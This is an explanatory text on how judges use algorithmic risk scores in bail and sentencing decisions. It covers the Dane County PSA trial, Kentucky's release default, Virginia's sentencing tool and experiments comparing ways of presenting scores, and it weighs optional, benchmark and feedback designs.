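Jason Hanson, the commissioner who heard the overwhelming majority of the first hearings in the trial, used the printout selectively. He began with the score for missed court dates and the record behind it, then checked whether the defendant had another case pending, which the prosecutor did not always know. He paid little attention to the violence flag, which he thought too coarse, or to the overall recommendation, which he suspected was based more on a debate about community standards than on evidence. Much of the printout's value to him came from the assessors' research.

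Other commissioners could use the PSA differently. PBS Wisconsin reported on a Dane County hearing for a man who was accused of domestic violence and had missed a court date. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash bail, and the defence asked for a signature bond. The commissioner called it a close call and followed the PSA, which supported a signature bond.

### The trial and what it found

A clerk numbered the cases in sequence as they arrived. The commissioner and both lawyers received the printout only if the last digit was even. Prosecutors could not see the pending numbers, so they could not steer a case into either group. The county assigned cases this way until the end of 2019.

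*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) and *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) both analyse the first 12 months. They count only each person's first case, which leaves 1,891 cases. The assessors calculated a score in every case, so the researchers could compare the commissioner's decisions with the recommendation even when he had not seen it.

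| Recommendation | Commissioner's decision | Score not shown (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70% of the time. In the trial's counts, that is the agreement rate when the commissioner had *not* seen the recommendation (69.9%). When he had seen it, he agreed in 75.5% of cases. Most of the agreement therefore had nothing to do with the score. His decisions often matched the tool's recommendations because both were based on similar facts.

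The difference of 5.6 percentage points is the effect of showing him the score, with a margin of error of about 4 points either way. He followed both kinds of recommendation more often when he had the printout. When the recommendation was cash bail, he imposed it in 43% of cases without the printout and 52% with it. When the recommendation was a signature bond, he ordered one in 85% of cases without the printout and 89% with it. These shifts nearly cancelled out, so the overall share of defendants who received cash bail rose only from 25% to 26%.

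Selective labels, which here affect everyone who received cash bail, make it harder to measure whether these changes improved the decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues found a way around this problem that relies on the random assignment. The counts that Imai and colleagues published for new offences illustrate how it works.

| | Score not shown | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new offence | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
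| Signature bond, new offence | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

Call *s* the share of defendants who would commit no new offence on a signature bond. Because the cases were divided at random, *s* should be about the same in both groups. These defendants either received a signature bond, and so appear in the first row, or received cash bail unnecessarily. The share with unnecessary cash bail is therefore *s* − 52.4% without the score and *s* − 53.1% with it. Nobody knows *s*, but it cancels when we subtract, so unnecessary bail was 0.7 points lower when the commissioner saw the score. Mistaken releases, meaning signature bonds followed by a new offence, fell by 1.1 points. In total, wrong decisions fell by just under 2 points, a difference that chance could easily produce.

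Ben-Michael and colleagues, who also adjusted for the characteristics of each case, found no significant change in wrong decisions for new offences, violent offences or missed court dates. They looked for the cases in which showing the score would help most. The best rule they found was to show it only when both risk scores were fairly high and the violence flag was raised. This would have led to only about one fewer wrong decision in every 100 cases.

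The method assumes that the printout could affect a defendant's later behaviour only through the bail decision. Dane County's routine made this assumption somewhat less plausible. The commissioner usually mentioned the score in front of the defendant. Also, when he did not specify a level of supervision, pretrial staff used the recommended level in cases with a printout and their own judgment in cases without one.

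Imai and colleagues found some signs that the score made decisions more lenient for women at every level of risk and stricter for higher-risk men, but they found no clear effect on racial differences. Only 400 of the 1,891 defendants were women, so the finding about them is tentative.

### What the null result can and cannot rule out

The trial was large enough to rule out a dramatic improvement from showing this tool to this commissioner. New offences followed in 28.0% of cases without the printout and 27.3% with it. Allowing for chance, the true effect of the printout could be anything from a fall of about 4.7 points to a rise of about 3.4. The 2018 simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues suggested that letting an algorithm decide who is released could reduce crime by up to 24.7%. A reduction of that size would have brought the Dane County rate down to about 21%, a fall of about 7 points,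 which is outside the trial's range.

Smaller effects remain possible. The counts in the second table are compatible with the printout having prevented up to 9 wrong decisions per 100 cases or caused up to 6. This uncertainty matters most for violent offences, which followed in 5.2% of cases without the score and 6.3% with it. The difference could easily be chance, but the data are also compatible with a rise of 3 percentage points, more than half the rate without the score.

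Ben-Michael and colleagues still used these interim data in their paper, published in *PNAS* in September 2025. Danser, Greiner and colleagues had already summarised the results for all 30 months in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (2024). They again found modest changes in decisions and no significant changes in outcomes. Among defendants with a score of 5 out of 6 for new offences, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner saw the score, compared with 58% when he did not. New offences followed in 28% of all cases with the printout and 27% without it. Missed court dates, violent offences, days in jail and the measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either. The first 12 months had supplied roughly 40% of the cases, so the margin of error for new offences in the full trial should be around 2.5 percentage points.

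Danser and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call their best guesses. One is that the PSA was poor at telling risky defendants from safe ones in Dane County, where people scored as likely to miss court dates missed only slightly more of them than people with low scores.

The other is that bail made little difference to how defendants behaved. The lab estimates that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If so, even an excellent score could have done little. If the printout changes 6 decisions in every 100 and the people affected are typical, only 0.3 people in every 100 would behave differently, which is too few for a trial of this size to detect. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a score would do where the judge's decision has more influence over what happens next, for example where the judge can order detention outright.

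The trial also provides little evidence about judges in general, because one man made most of the decisions. He thought that as he grew familiar with the PSA, he could guess part of the result in cases where he had no printout. If he was right, the tool partly informed even his unaided decisions, and the trial understates the PSA's effect on a judge new to it. He believed that it had improved his decisions. When the researchers asked him in 2019 how he would react if it turned out to have had no effect, he said he would be "astonished".

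The trial also could not test the main objection to the optional design, that the outcome depends on the judge. In the first year's data, Greiner and colleagues found that the type and amount of bail varied less when the commissioner saw the score, an effect they describe as strong. The score seems to have made one person more consistent, but the trial can't show whether it would bring a strict judge and a lenient one closer together.

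The county ended the randomization four years before the final results came. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that from 3 January 2020 the assessors would print the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* still described the scores as something that commissioners may use but need not follow.

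### Virginia: a score at sentencing

Virginia has used a risk tool at sentencing since the early 2000s, because legislators wanted to lock up fewer low-risk offenders. The tool covers people convicted of drug, fraud and theft offences whom the state's sentencing guidelines would otherwise send to jail or prison. If a person's score is low enough, it recommends an alternative such as probation.

Virginia's rules gave judges wide discretion. The state's guidelines are advisory. State law requires a judge who departs from them to give a written reason, but a defendant cannot appeal on the ground that the judge ignored them. Judges could reject the tool's recommendation without giving a reason, because the ordinary jail or prison term also counted as following the guidelines. Kentucky's bail law, by contrast, required judges to explain some departures from the score.

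Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the scores had some influence on Virginia's judges, who gave longer sentences to people who scored high and shorter ones to people who scored low. But they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges often departed from the recommendations. Departures linked to a defendant's age, marital status or employment made sentences more lenient, while those linked to race made sentences longer for Black defendants.

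Young defendants were among those who benefited most. The tool gave them higher scores because they reoffend more often, but judges have long been more lenient with young people, whom they regard as less blameworthy. The optional design is meant to allow this kind of departure from the score, since the judge is pursuing an aim that the tool leaves out.

The longer sentences for Black defendants have no such justification. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that they may reflect bias against an out-group, people whom the judge sees as different. Some of the gap could instead come from case facts that the researchers could not see, but a court cannot easily tell the two apart if it lets judges depart from the score without giving reasons.

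Stevenson and Doleac also estimated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool's recommendations on alternatives to prison. Sentences would have been shorter, fewer people would have gone to prison, and reoffending would have been slightly higher. They assumed that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges had good reasons, not recorded in the data, for imprisoning the people they did, reoffending would have risen by more than the estimate. Subject to that caveat, judges' freedom to ignore the score seems to have held back the policy the legislature wanted.

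The tool's influence also shrank over time. Judges may have learned that the scores were not very informative, or they may have returned to old habits once the tool was no longer new. These explanations are hard to separate with the data. Either way, a court that adopts an optional score should not assume its first-year effect will last.

### Reviews of real-world effects

The combined results from courts and other agencies that adopted risk tools look more favourable than those of the Dane County trial. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review by Viljoen and colleagues (2019), which pooled 22 observational studies and found reductions in both incarceration (odds ratio 0.63) and reoffending (odds ratio 0.85). An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome with and without the tool, and a value of 1 means no difference. If half of all defendants would be locked up without the tool, a ratio of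 0.63 lowers that share to about 39%, and if 30% would reoffend, a ratio of 0.85 lowers that share to about 27%.

These gains would be worthwhile if the tools caused them, but the reviewers judged that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias and rated the overall strength of the evidence as low.

Anyone comparing results before and after Dane County adopted the PSA could have mistaken the effects of other reforms for effects of the tool. Less than a year before adopting it, the county changed its rules to bring people to their first hearing sooner, which cut the median wait from 64.5 hours to 47.7. Around the same time, it began texting defendants reminders of their court dates and stopped requiring a drug test of everyone it released. The randomised trial avoided this problem because the reforms applied equally to cases with and without a printout.

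Lawson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 21 articles on whether risk tools affect racial and ethnic groups differently in practice. They found little evidence that the tools do, but they too reported a shortage of good studies. Their finding should not reassure a court that leaves the use of scores to each judge, because an average across many places can hide a pattern like Virginia's, where the disparity appeared when judges departed from the tool.

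## The benchmark design: the score as the starting point

In its full form, the benchmark design has five steps:

1. Staff or software calculate the score.
2. A fixed rule turns the score into a default, such as release without money bail.
3. The judge or officer follows the default or departs from it.
4. Anyone who departs records a reason.
5. Somebody reviews the recorded reasons and tells the decision-makers what patterns they form.

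The printout in Dane County also included a recommendation, but the commissioner did not have to explain why he ignored it. The last two steps are meant to prevent such unexplained departures. Van Dijck warns that without rules on departures, the benchmark design is arbitrary too, because each person decides when a departure is allowed. He suggests two kinds of guideline.

A substantive guideline lists the facts that justify a departure, such as the seriousness of the crime. The US federal sentencing guidelines contain such a rule, although their starting point is a range of prison terms computed from the offence and the criminal record, not a risk score. A judge may go below the range if the prosecution tells the court that the defendant gave substantial help in investigating someone else.

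A procedural guideline lets the decision-maker depart from the score on the basis of any fact, but requires a particular step first. Usually the decision-maker must explain the departure, a rule known as "comply or explain". A law Kentucky passed in 2011 required judges to give a reason for rejecting the bail recommendation, and the Dutch probation service has a similar rule for its officers.

Substantive rules make decisions more predictable, but they cover only the facts the drafters thought of. Private information is often something nobody would have listed, such as an employer's promise to keep a job open. A badly drafted list can also count the same fact twice, for example by allowing harsher treatment for a long record when the score already includes earlier convictions. Procedural rules avoid both problems, but they make decisions more consistent only if somebody compares the reasons.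 In Van Dijck's version of "comply or explain", the organisation does this by collecting and analysing departures and reporting the results to its staff.

### Why a default matters when it adds no information

Suppose a judge knows that a defendant is a moderate risk, and that local policy recommends release for everyone at moderate risk. The judge then learns nothing new about the defendant from the word "release" on the form. If judges used recommendations only as information, they would decide this case the same way with or without the recommendation.

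One reason they may not is anchoring, the influence of a number seen first on the judgment that follows. Van Dijck sees this as the difference between the benchmark design and the optional one. He thinks people's view of the anchor will depend on whether they accept group data as the starting point for a decision about an individual, and whether they trust the correlations in the tool. Anchoring is easier to isolate in a laboratory, where Green and Chen (2019) compared a preset default with other ways of presenting a score.

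Another reason is blame, an explanation that the economist Alex Albright of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis develops in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025). If a judge releases someone on a recommendation and that person commits another crime, the judge can blame whoever wrote the recommendation. After New York changed its bail laws, judges in New York City routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Departing from a recommendation can expose an official to more blame. In 2021 the district attorney in Milwaukee faced calls for his removal over the low bail set for a man who went on to commit a lethal crime, partly because the bail did not match the risk assessment.

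Following a score can damage a judge's reputation too. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of judges making pretrial decisions, notes that scores can misrepresent risk in ways that undermine the legitimacy of the officials who use them. But the public can rarely tell that a particular score was wrong, whereas it is easy to report that a defendant committed a crime after a judge released them against the score's advice.

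Evidence that defaults themselves affect decisions predates the current tools. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) studied cases in which the sentence recommended by the guidelines had been miscalculated. Mistakenly high or low recommendations still affected the sentences, even after they controlled for other case characteristics. Hausman (2024) found that release rates at the US immigration enforcement agency fell by half after it stopped issuing recommendations to release. The agency changed its risk predictions at the same time, so the recommendations may not explain the whole fall.

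### A model in which departing is costly

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) modeled the idea mathematically in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. In their model, a tool recommends release or detention. The judge, who also has private information, sees the recommendation and makes the decision.

The model charges society for two kinds of mistake. Detaining someone who would have behaved costs *c*₁, and releasing someone who then commits a crime or misses court costs *c*₂. The judge cares about both costs but also suffers an extra loss when a mistake goes against the recommendation. This extra loss is Δ₁ for a mistaken detention and Δ₂ for a mistaken release. The judge's loss in each case is therefore:

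| Recommendation | Decision | Person would behave | Person would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 0 | *c*₂ |
| Release | Detain | *c*₁ + Δ₁ | 0 |
| Detain | Release | 0 | *c*₂ + Δ₂ |
| Detain | Detain | *c*₁ | 0 |

Let *p* be the judge's estimate of the probability of failure, given all available information, including the recommendation. When the tool recommends detention, the judge expects a loss of *p*(*c*₂ + Δ₂) from release and (1 − *p*)*c*₁ from detention. The judge releases the person only if *p* is no higher than *c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂ + Δ₂). Without the extra loss Δ₂, the limit would be *c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂). The recommendation changes *p*, which is useful if the tool uses information the judge doesn't have. It also lowers the limit, which makes the judge detain people whom society would be better off releasing.

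McLaughlin and Spiess prove that as the extra losses Δ₁ and Δ₂ grow, judges follow the tool more often and society's losses never fall. When the extra losses are very large, the judge departs from the recommendation only when sure of being right. If the tool is also much less informative than the hearing, the court would do better with no recommendation. Pennington County's court-date score would have been a bad default for Native American defendants because it tended to rank them in the wrong order. Any penalty for departing from it would have discouraged the departures that were most needed.

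The two extra losses can differ in size. Because of selective labels, only mistaken releases come to light. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore expect judges to be more afraid of rejecting a recommendation to detain than one to release. They also expect the effect to be stronger when a decision-maker has little experience or knows little about the case, which fits a bail hearing that lasts a few minutes.

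Blame is one possible source of the extra loss, and loss aversion is another. Prospect theory, an influential account of how people make risky choices, holds that people give losses more weight than equal gains, both measured from some reference point. If the recommendation sets that point, the formula above follows. A judge who gives losses twice the weight of gains behaves as if Δ₂ equalled *c*₂.

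### A worked example

A simpler version of the model fits "comply or explain" better. In it, every departure from the score puts the same burden on the judge, whether or not it turns out to be a mistake. The burden might be the time needed to write a reason, or an awkward conversation with a supervisor.

Suppose that a failure after release carries a loss of 1, detention a loss of 0.40, and departing from a recommendation to detain an extra loss of 0.08 for the judge. The expected loss from release is *p*, the risk of failure, so a judge who could depart freely would release anyone with a risk below 40%. With the extra 0.08, the judge releases only if *p* + 0.08 is less than 0.40, which means a risk below 32%.

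Suppose the tool gives 100 people a risk of 50% each and recommends detaining them. Facts from their hearings divide them into three groups.

| Risk after the hearing | People | Harm per release | Harm per detention | Free to depart | Departure costs 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Release | Release |
| 35% | 20 | 0.35 | 0.40 | Release | Detain |
| 65% | 60 | 0.65 | 0.40 | Detain | Detain |

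The burden of departing from the recommendation raises the agreement rate from 60% to 80% and the total expected harm from 35 to 36. The judge still acts on strong private information, so the harm is lower than the 40 that would result from following the tool in every case. A higher burden would remove this advantage. If it were 0.40, the judge would never release anyone against the recommendation, even someone certain to behave. A rule that requires a supervisor's approval could come close to that.

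The example simplifies the model by counting every detention as a loss of 0.40, whereas McLaughlin and Spiess count detention as a loss only when the person would have behaved. With the same numbers, the limit in their version is about 29% without the fixed penalty of 0.08 and 23% with it. A penalty of 0.35 that applies only when a release goes wrong would lower the limit by the same amount, because a 23% chance of a 0.35 penalty is an expected penalty of about 0.08.

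A recommendation to release can have the opposite effect. Albright theorizes that it reduces the penalty a judge faces when a release goes wrong. If it lowered the judge's perceived penalty for a failure from 1 to 0.80, the judge would release people with risks up to 50%, even though nobody's estimate of the risk had changed.

### Kentucky's recommendation to release

Kentucky tested this theory without intending to. The state has scored defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* (2025). By spring 2011, pretrial officers were interviewing each new arrestee, assigning them 0 to 24 points and telephoning a judge within 24 hours of booking. Scores of 0 to 5 were low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The officer could tell the judge the risk level but not the points. The judge took a few minutes to decide.

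House Bill 463 took effect on 8 June 2011 in response to growth in the number of people incarcerated. It made release without money bail the default for people at low or moderate risk. A judge could still require money bail by giving the officer a reason, and a few spoken words such as "flight risk" were enough. The law made no recommendation for people at high risk.

The new default differed greatly from judges' existing practice. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had waived money bail in only 32% of all cases. Albright calculates that a default matching existing practice would have covered scores below 4 instead of scores below 14. Either default could have used the same predictions, so the choice between them was political.

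Albright analysed about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, a period when the scoring method did not change. The analysis excludes offences for which the law also directed police to issue a citation instead of making an arrest, because those cases would have changed the mix of people judges saw. High-risk cases, where no recommendation applied, show what would probably have happened without one. The share of low- and moderate-risk cases decided without money bail rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk cases, from a base of 31%.

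The new default may not explain the whole increase. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had apparently ignored. To measure this, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation is the same on both sides. Before the law, people just below that line were 7.9 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than people just above it. Afterwards, they were 9.9 points more likely. If the label mattered equally to every judge who heard it, judges were already using it in about 80% of cases before the law.

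Comparing people just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk shows the effect of the recommendation itself. Before the law, those just below the line were 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. Afterwards the gap was 12.7 points. The wider use of risk levels can account for at most 1.6 points of that 6.2-point increase. The recommendation's effect is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points, which is large for a group in which only 16% avoided money bail without it.

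A simpler check supports the same conclusion. Judges hardly needed a score to recognise the lowest-risk defendants, who were accused of a misdemeanour and had no risk points. Yet even for them, the share of decisions without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

These results are hard to explain if a recommendation only conveys information, but they are weaker evidence that blame is the explanation. The duty to give a reason began at the same time as the default, so some judges may have followed the recommendation to avoid giving one. Others may have followed it out of respect for the legislature. The estimates at the two lines also rest on less than three months of data from before the law, and Albright notes that the earlier figures are much less precise.

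The default raised the share of cases in which judges did not require money by 15 points, from 31% to 46%, so they still demanded it in more than half of the cases where the law recommended against it. Dane County's commissioner, who needed no reason to depart from his printout, agreed with it far more often. The difference probably has less to do with the rules on departures than with what each place recommended. Dane County's recommendations were close to what the commissioner would have done anyway.

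### Release, fading and race

Some defendants get out of jail by paying money bail, while others avoid money bail but stay in custody for other reasons. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson used records of more than a million Kentucky cases to examine the same law's effect on release. She found a significant change in the bail that judges set but only a small increase in the number of people released. Missed court dates and crime before trial also rose.

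Stevenson found that the changes faded as judges returned to their earlier habits. Virginia's sentencing tool also lost influence over time, and judges there could reject it without giving a reason. Kentucky required a reason, but this evidently did not prevent the same decline. Albright's 2025 analysis gives a better estimate of the recommendation's initial effect, but it stops two years after the law, so it does not overturn the finding that the effect wore off.

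The results on race depend on which outcome is measured. Stevenson found that the law had no effect on racial gaps in pretrial detention after allowing for different trends across regions. In earlier work on the bail decision itself, Albright found that judges rejected the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk. Both findings can be true, because a gap in who must pay bail does not always lead to a gap in who stays in jail. But if judges choose when to apply the default, it cannot guarantee that defendants with the same score get the same decision.

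Kentucky later went further and automatically released some people accused of low-level offences without bail. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, found that this programme cut the total hours people spent in detention by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests rose by 0.7 points, though the rise in rearrests could be due to chance. The programme reduced detention by removing the decision from judges, which also prevented them from using private information.

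### Just above a category line

A score can act as a benchmark even without an attached recommendation. A judge may read "high risk" as advice to detain. McLaughlin and Spiess call this an implicit recommendation and show that it can distort decisions in the same way as an explicit one.

COMPAS, the tool used in Broward County, Florida, changes its risk label at scores of 5 and 8. Bo Cowgill (2018), in *The Impact of Algorithms on Judicial Discretion*, used these cutoffs to study the county's judges. People just below and just above a cutoff have nearly the same predicted risk and should be similar in other ways, so if courts treat them differently, the label is the likely cause. Albright summarises the result as evidence that a change of label itself affects criminal proceedings.

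Albright's Kentucky figures show how large such an effect can be. Decisions differed by 9.9 percentage points between people just below and just above the line between low and moderate risk, although the law recommended the same thing for both groups. One point on a 24-point scale changed the risk label the judge heard, which changed the decision for about one person in ten near the line.

This kind of study measures the effect only for people close to a cutoff between categories. Somebody in the middle of a category might have received the same decision under any label. Such a study also cannot show that labels make decisions worse overall, since a judge who hears "moderate" may still decide better than one who hears nothing. Even so, the finding is a reason for courts to show the probability next to the label, because a judge who sees 29% and 31% is less likely to treat the two people as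 different kinds of defendant.

### Whether required reasons improve departures

The case for requiring reasons is that the requirement filters out careless departures from the score. In the worked example, the burden of 0.08 did harm because the judge's estimates were correct. Suppose instead that some of the 20 people whom the judge puts at 35% made a good impression that had no bearing on their risk, and that their true risk is the 50% the tool gave them. If this is true of more than a third of them, the average risk in the group exceeds 40%, and detaining all 20 does less harm than releasing them. The burden of departing then improves the outcome by deterring an overconfident judge.

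Evidence from real bail decisions suggests that overconfidence is common. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges' overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. A duty to give reasons puts the same burden on both groups, so it would improve a court's decisions by discouraging most judges from overriding the algorithm, but would also discourage the judges whose overrides are better than its recommendations.

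How well the filter works depends on what counts as a reason. "Flight risk" is a poor reason because Kentucky's tool was built partly to predict missed court dates, so a judge who cites it is disagreeing with the score without naming anything the score left out. If the judge says instead that the defendant bought a one-way ticket abroad, that adds a fact somebody can check. A rule could require reasons of this second kind without limiting which facts may count. Giving them would take judges more effort, and under the model they would then keep quiet about moderately important facts.

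Requiring judges to give reasons for departing from a recommendation is unlikely to discipline them for long if nobody reads those reasons. Garrett and Monahan recount in *Judging Risk* that a federal judge found local judges in Harris County, Texas, had departed from as many as 66% of the pretrial staff's recommendations to release defendants. The pattern came to light only through a lawsuit over the whole bail system, but a routine review could have found it earlier by counting each judge's departures. Reviewers would also need to look at departures that turned out well. If they review a case only after a released defendant commits a crime, they add to judges' fear of blame and learn nothing about the people detained unnecessarily.

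It also matters which departures from the default a judge must explain. Kentucky required a reason only from judges who wanted to be stricter. Mistaken detentions normally stay hidden, which pushes judges towards detaining, and Kentucky's rule may have offset some of that pressure. Requiring reasons only for leniency would add to it. Requiring reasons in both directions would leave the existing imbalance in place, even though such a rule looks neutral.

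The Kentucky studies cannot show how much requiring reasons contributed, because the state introduced the default, the duty to explain and the duty to consider the score on the same day. To isolate that effect, a court would have to give all its judges the same recommendation and require reasons in only some cases, chosen at random. It could then compare how often judges departed from it and how the people they released behaved in the two groups.

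As another remedy, McLaughlin and Spiess suggest making fewer recommendations. The tool would recommend release when the risk is clearly low and detention when it is clearly high, and would show "don't know" in between. If judges feel free to decide when they see "don't know", a well-chosen rule of this kind does at least as well as either the judge or the tool alone. Where judges would read a score as a recommendation anyway, the court could withhold middling scores altogether. This throws away information, but scores near the limit provide little useful information, and judges' fear of departing from them can do more harm than withholding them. The remedy depends on judges not treating a missing score as a signal. If they came to believe that it usually meant trouble, they would read it as a recommendation too.

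## The feedback design: judging first and then seeing the score

Under the feedback design, the decision-maker sees the score only after recording a judgment. The score is feedback to the decision-maker. Outcome feedback, which sends information about later offences to the people who maintain the tool, is a separate practice.

Van Dijck gives the example of a parole officer who assesses a prisoner and then compares that assessment with the tool's prediction. He thinks judging first addresses the drawbacks of the benchmark design, and he considers both designs less arbitrary than the optional one.

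Suppose a judge reads the file, hears both lawyers and records a 30% risk that the defendant will miss court. The software locks that estimate and then shows the tool's score of 60%. The judge now has to explain the 30-point gap. The judge may have overlooked a missed court date in the file, in which case the estimate should rise. But if the defendant missed that date because of a hospital stay, which the tool could not take into account, the estimate should stay close to 30%. The judge settles on 40%, and the court keeps all three numbers.

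The judge's first estimate can be compared with the score only if both use the same scale and predict the same outcome. A judge who has written "release" cannot tell how far that decision is from a score of 60%. The court also has to keep the score out of the hearing until the judge has recorded an estimate. In Dane County both lawyers had the printout, and in Kentucky the pretrial officer told the judge the risk level over the telephone, so both places would have to change their procedures.

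### Two kinds of anchor

Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, describe the standard account of anchoring. People who see a number before making their own estimate ask whether it is right, then adjust it, and tend to stop adjusting too soon. A judge who starts from a score of 60% might come down to 50% after hearing about the hospital, but would have reached 30% without the score. Recording an estimate before seeing the score prevents this, because the score cannot affect how the judge reads the file.

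But the judge's own 30% now comes first, and the judge may adjust that too little as well. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) lists other reasons people find it hard to revise a decision. They dislike wasting effort already spent, feel uncomfortable holding conflicting beliefs, and favour evidence that supports their existing view. People also regret a bad outcome more if they reversed a decision to get there, even when reversing improves results on average. A judge whose first answer is on record may have another reason to keep it, since a large revision could look like an admission of carelessness.

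### Weight of advice

Researchers measure how far people move towards a score with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (score − first estimate)

For the judge in the example, the weight is (40 − 30) / (60 − 30) = 10/30, or one third. The final estimate is therefore two-thirds the judge's initial estimate and one-third the score. A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the score, and a weight of 1 means the judge adopted it. The weight is negative if the judge moves away from the score.

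The measure is unreliable when the first estimate is close to the score. A judge who moves from 58% to 62% after seeing a score of 60% has a weight of 2, although the estimate changed by only 4 points. Researchers therefore usually leave out cases in which the first estimate and the score differ by about 5 points or less. Averages can also mislead, since an average weight of one third could mean that every judge moved a third of the way to the score, or that one judge in three copied the score and the others ignored it. The measure also does not show whether a judge was right to move, which depends on whether the first estimate or the score was closer to the truth.

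### Green and Chen's comparison of six formats

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen tested several ways of presenting a score on the same pretrial task. They built a tool from the records of 47,141 felony defendants in the United States whom courts had released before trial. The tool used five facts, such as age and previous arrests, to predict whether a defendant would be rearrested or miss court. Its AUC of 0.66 was similar to that of tools already in use.

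Green and Chen recruited 1,156 participants online. Each participant read short profiles of 40 defendants from a set of 300 and estimated each defendant's risk in steps of 10 percentage points. Each estimate earned a score of 1 − (estimate − outcome)², where the outcome was 1 if the defendant was rearrested or missed court and 0 otherwise. For example, an estimate of 30% for a defendant whose outcome was 0 earned 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. Participants received a bonus based on their average score, which gave them a reason to state their true beliefs.

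Green and Chen assigned each participant at random to one of six formats.

| Format | What participants saw | Nearest design | Participants | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The profile only | No tool | 191 | 0.750 |
| RA Prediction | The profile and the risk score together | Optional | 200 | 0.774 |
| Default | The same, with the answer already set to the risk score | Benchmark | 195 | No significant difference from RA Prediction |
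| Update | The profile, then the risk score after a first estimate | Feedback | 186 | 0.782 |
| Explanation | The profile, the risk score and the facts that raised or lowered it | Optional, with reasons | 174 | No significant difference from RA Prediction |
| Feedback | The profile and the risk score, then what the defendant really did | None of the three | 210 | 0.751 |

The tool alone scored 0.803. The format that Green and Chen called "Feedback" is not the feedback design, which corresponds to Update.

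RA Prediction and Default only loosely match the optional and benchmark designs. Participants in RA Prediction could ignore the score but could not avoid seeing it. Those in Default could change the preset answer without giving a reason, so the format tested the influence of a starting point but not the effect of having to justify a change.

Update did best, closing 60% of the gap between unaided participants and the tool, compared with 46% for RA Prediction. The difference between the two formats was small, though, and only just statistically significant (p = 0.041). Update's lead over the benchmark format is even less certain. The overall average of 0.768 implies that Default and Explanation together scored about 0.777, and Green and Chen compared the formats only with RA Prediction. In a parallel experiment on loan applications with 732 participants, Update again came first, with 0.813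 against 0.802 for RA Prediction.

All these figures are close to what people could have scored without reading the profiles. Answering 50% every time gives a score of 0.750, exactly the average for unaided participants. Since 32.3% of the 300 defendants were rearrested or missed court, answering 30% every time gives 0.781, almost the same as Update. The best format helped people avoid poor estimates but did not make them good at telling higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones.

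Most of the gain from Update came before participants saw the score for the case they were judging. Their first estimates averaged 0.772, compared with 0.750 for people who never saw a score. Seeing the defendant's score added another 0.010. The first estimates also improved over the 40 cases, so Green and Chen conclude that earlier scores had trained the participants.

Judges would probably learn from the tool in the same way. Dane County's commissioner thought he could guess part of the PSA's result after using it for a while, and a judge under the feedback design would get that practice in every case. This is useful if the tool is sound, but if it ranks one group in the wrong order, as the court-date score did in Pennington County, judges could learn the mistake and repeat it in their first estimates. As judges learned from the tool, their first judgments would also become weaker evidence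 of what they would have decided without it.

Telling participants what each defendant had done removed nearly all the benefit of the score. After the first case, the share of estimates that matched the tool fell from 43% to an average of 26%, and more people answered 0% or 100%. They had seen that each defendant either offended or did not, and they seem to have started guessing the outcome instead of estimating the risk. Lin and colleagues found that results helped people learn how rare violent arrests were, but their participants were trying to get as many yes-or-no predictions right as possible, a task with no penalty for extreme answers.

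### Relying on the score at the right moments

Participants tended to perform better on average in formats where they matched the tool more often. This is unsurprising when the tool predicts better than they do and they have no information that it lacks. Oversight is harder than matching the tool because it requires people to follow accurate scores and reject inaccurate ones.

In the pretrial task, no format led participants to give the score more weight when it was more accurate. In the RA Prediction, Explanation and Feedback formats, they gave it less weight when it was more accurate. In the Default and Update formats, the weight they gave it had no clear relation to its accuracy. Participants using Update also tended to rate the tool as less accurate when it had done better on their set of cases. Racial gaps in how people responded to the score were smallest under Update but did not disappear.

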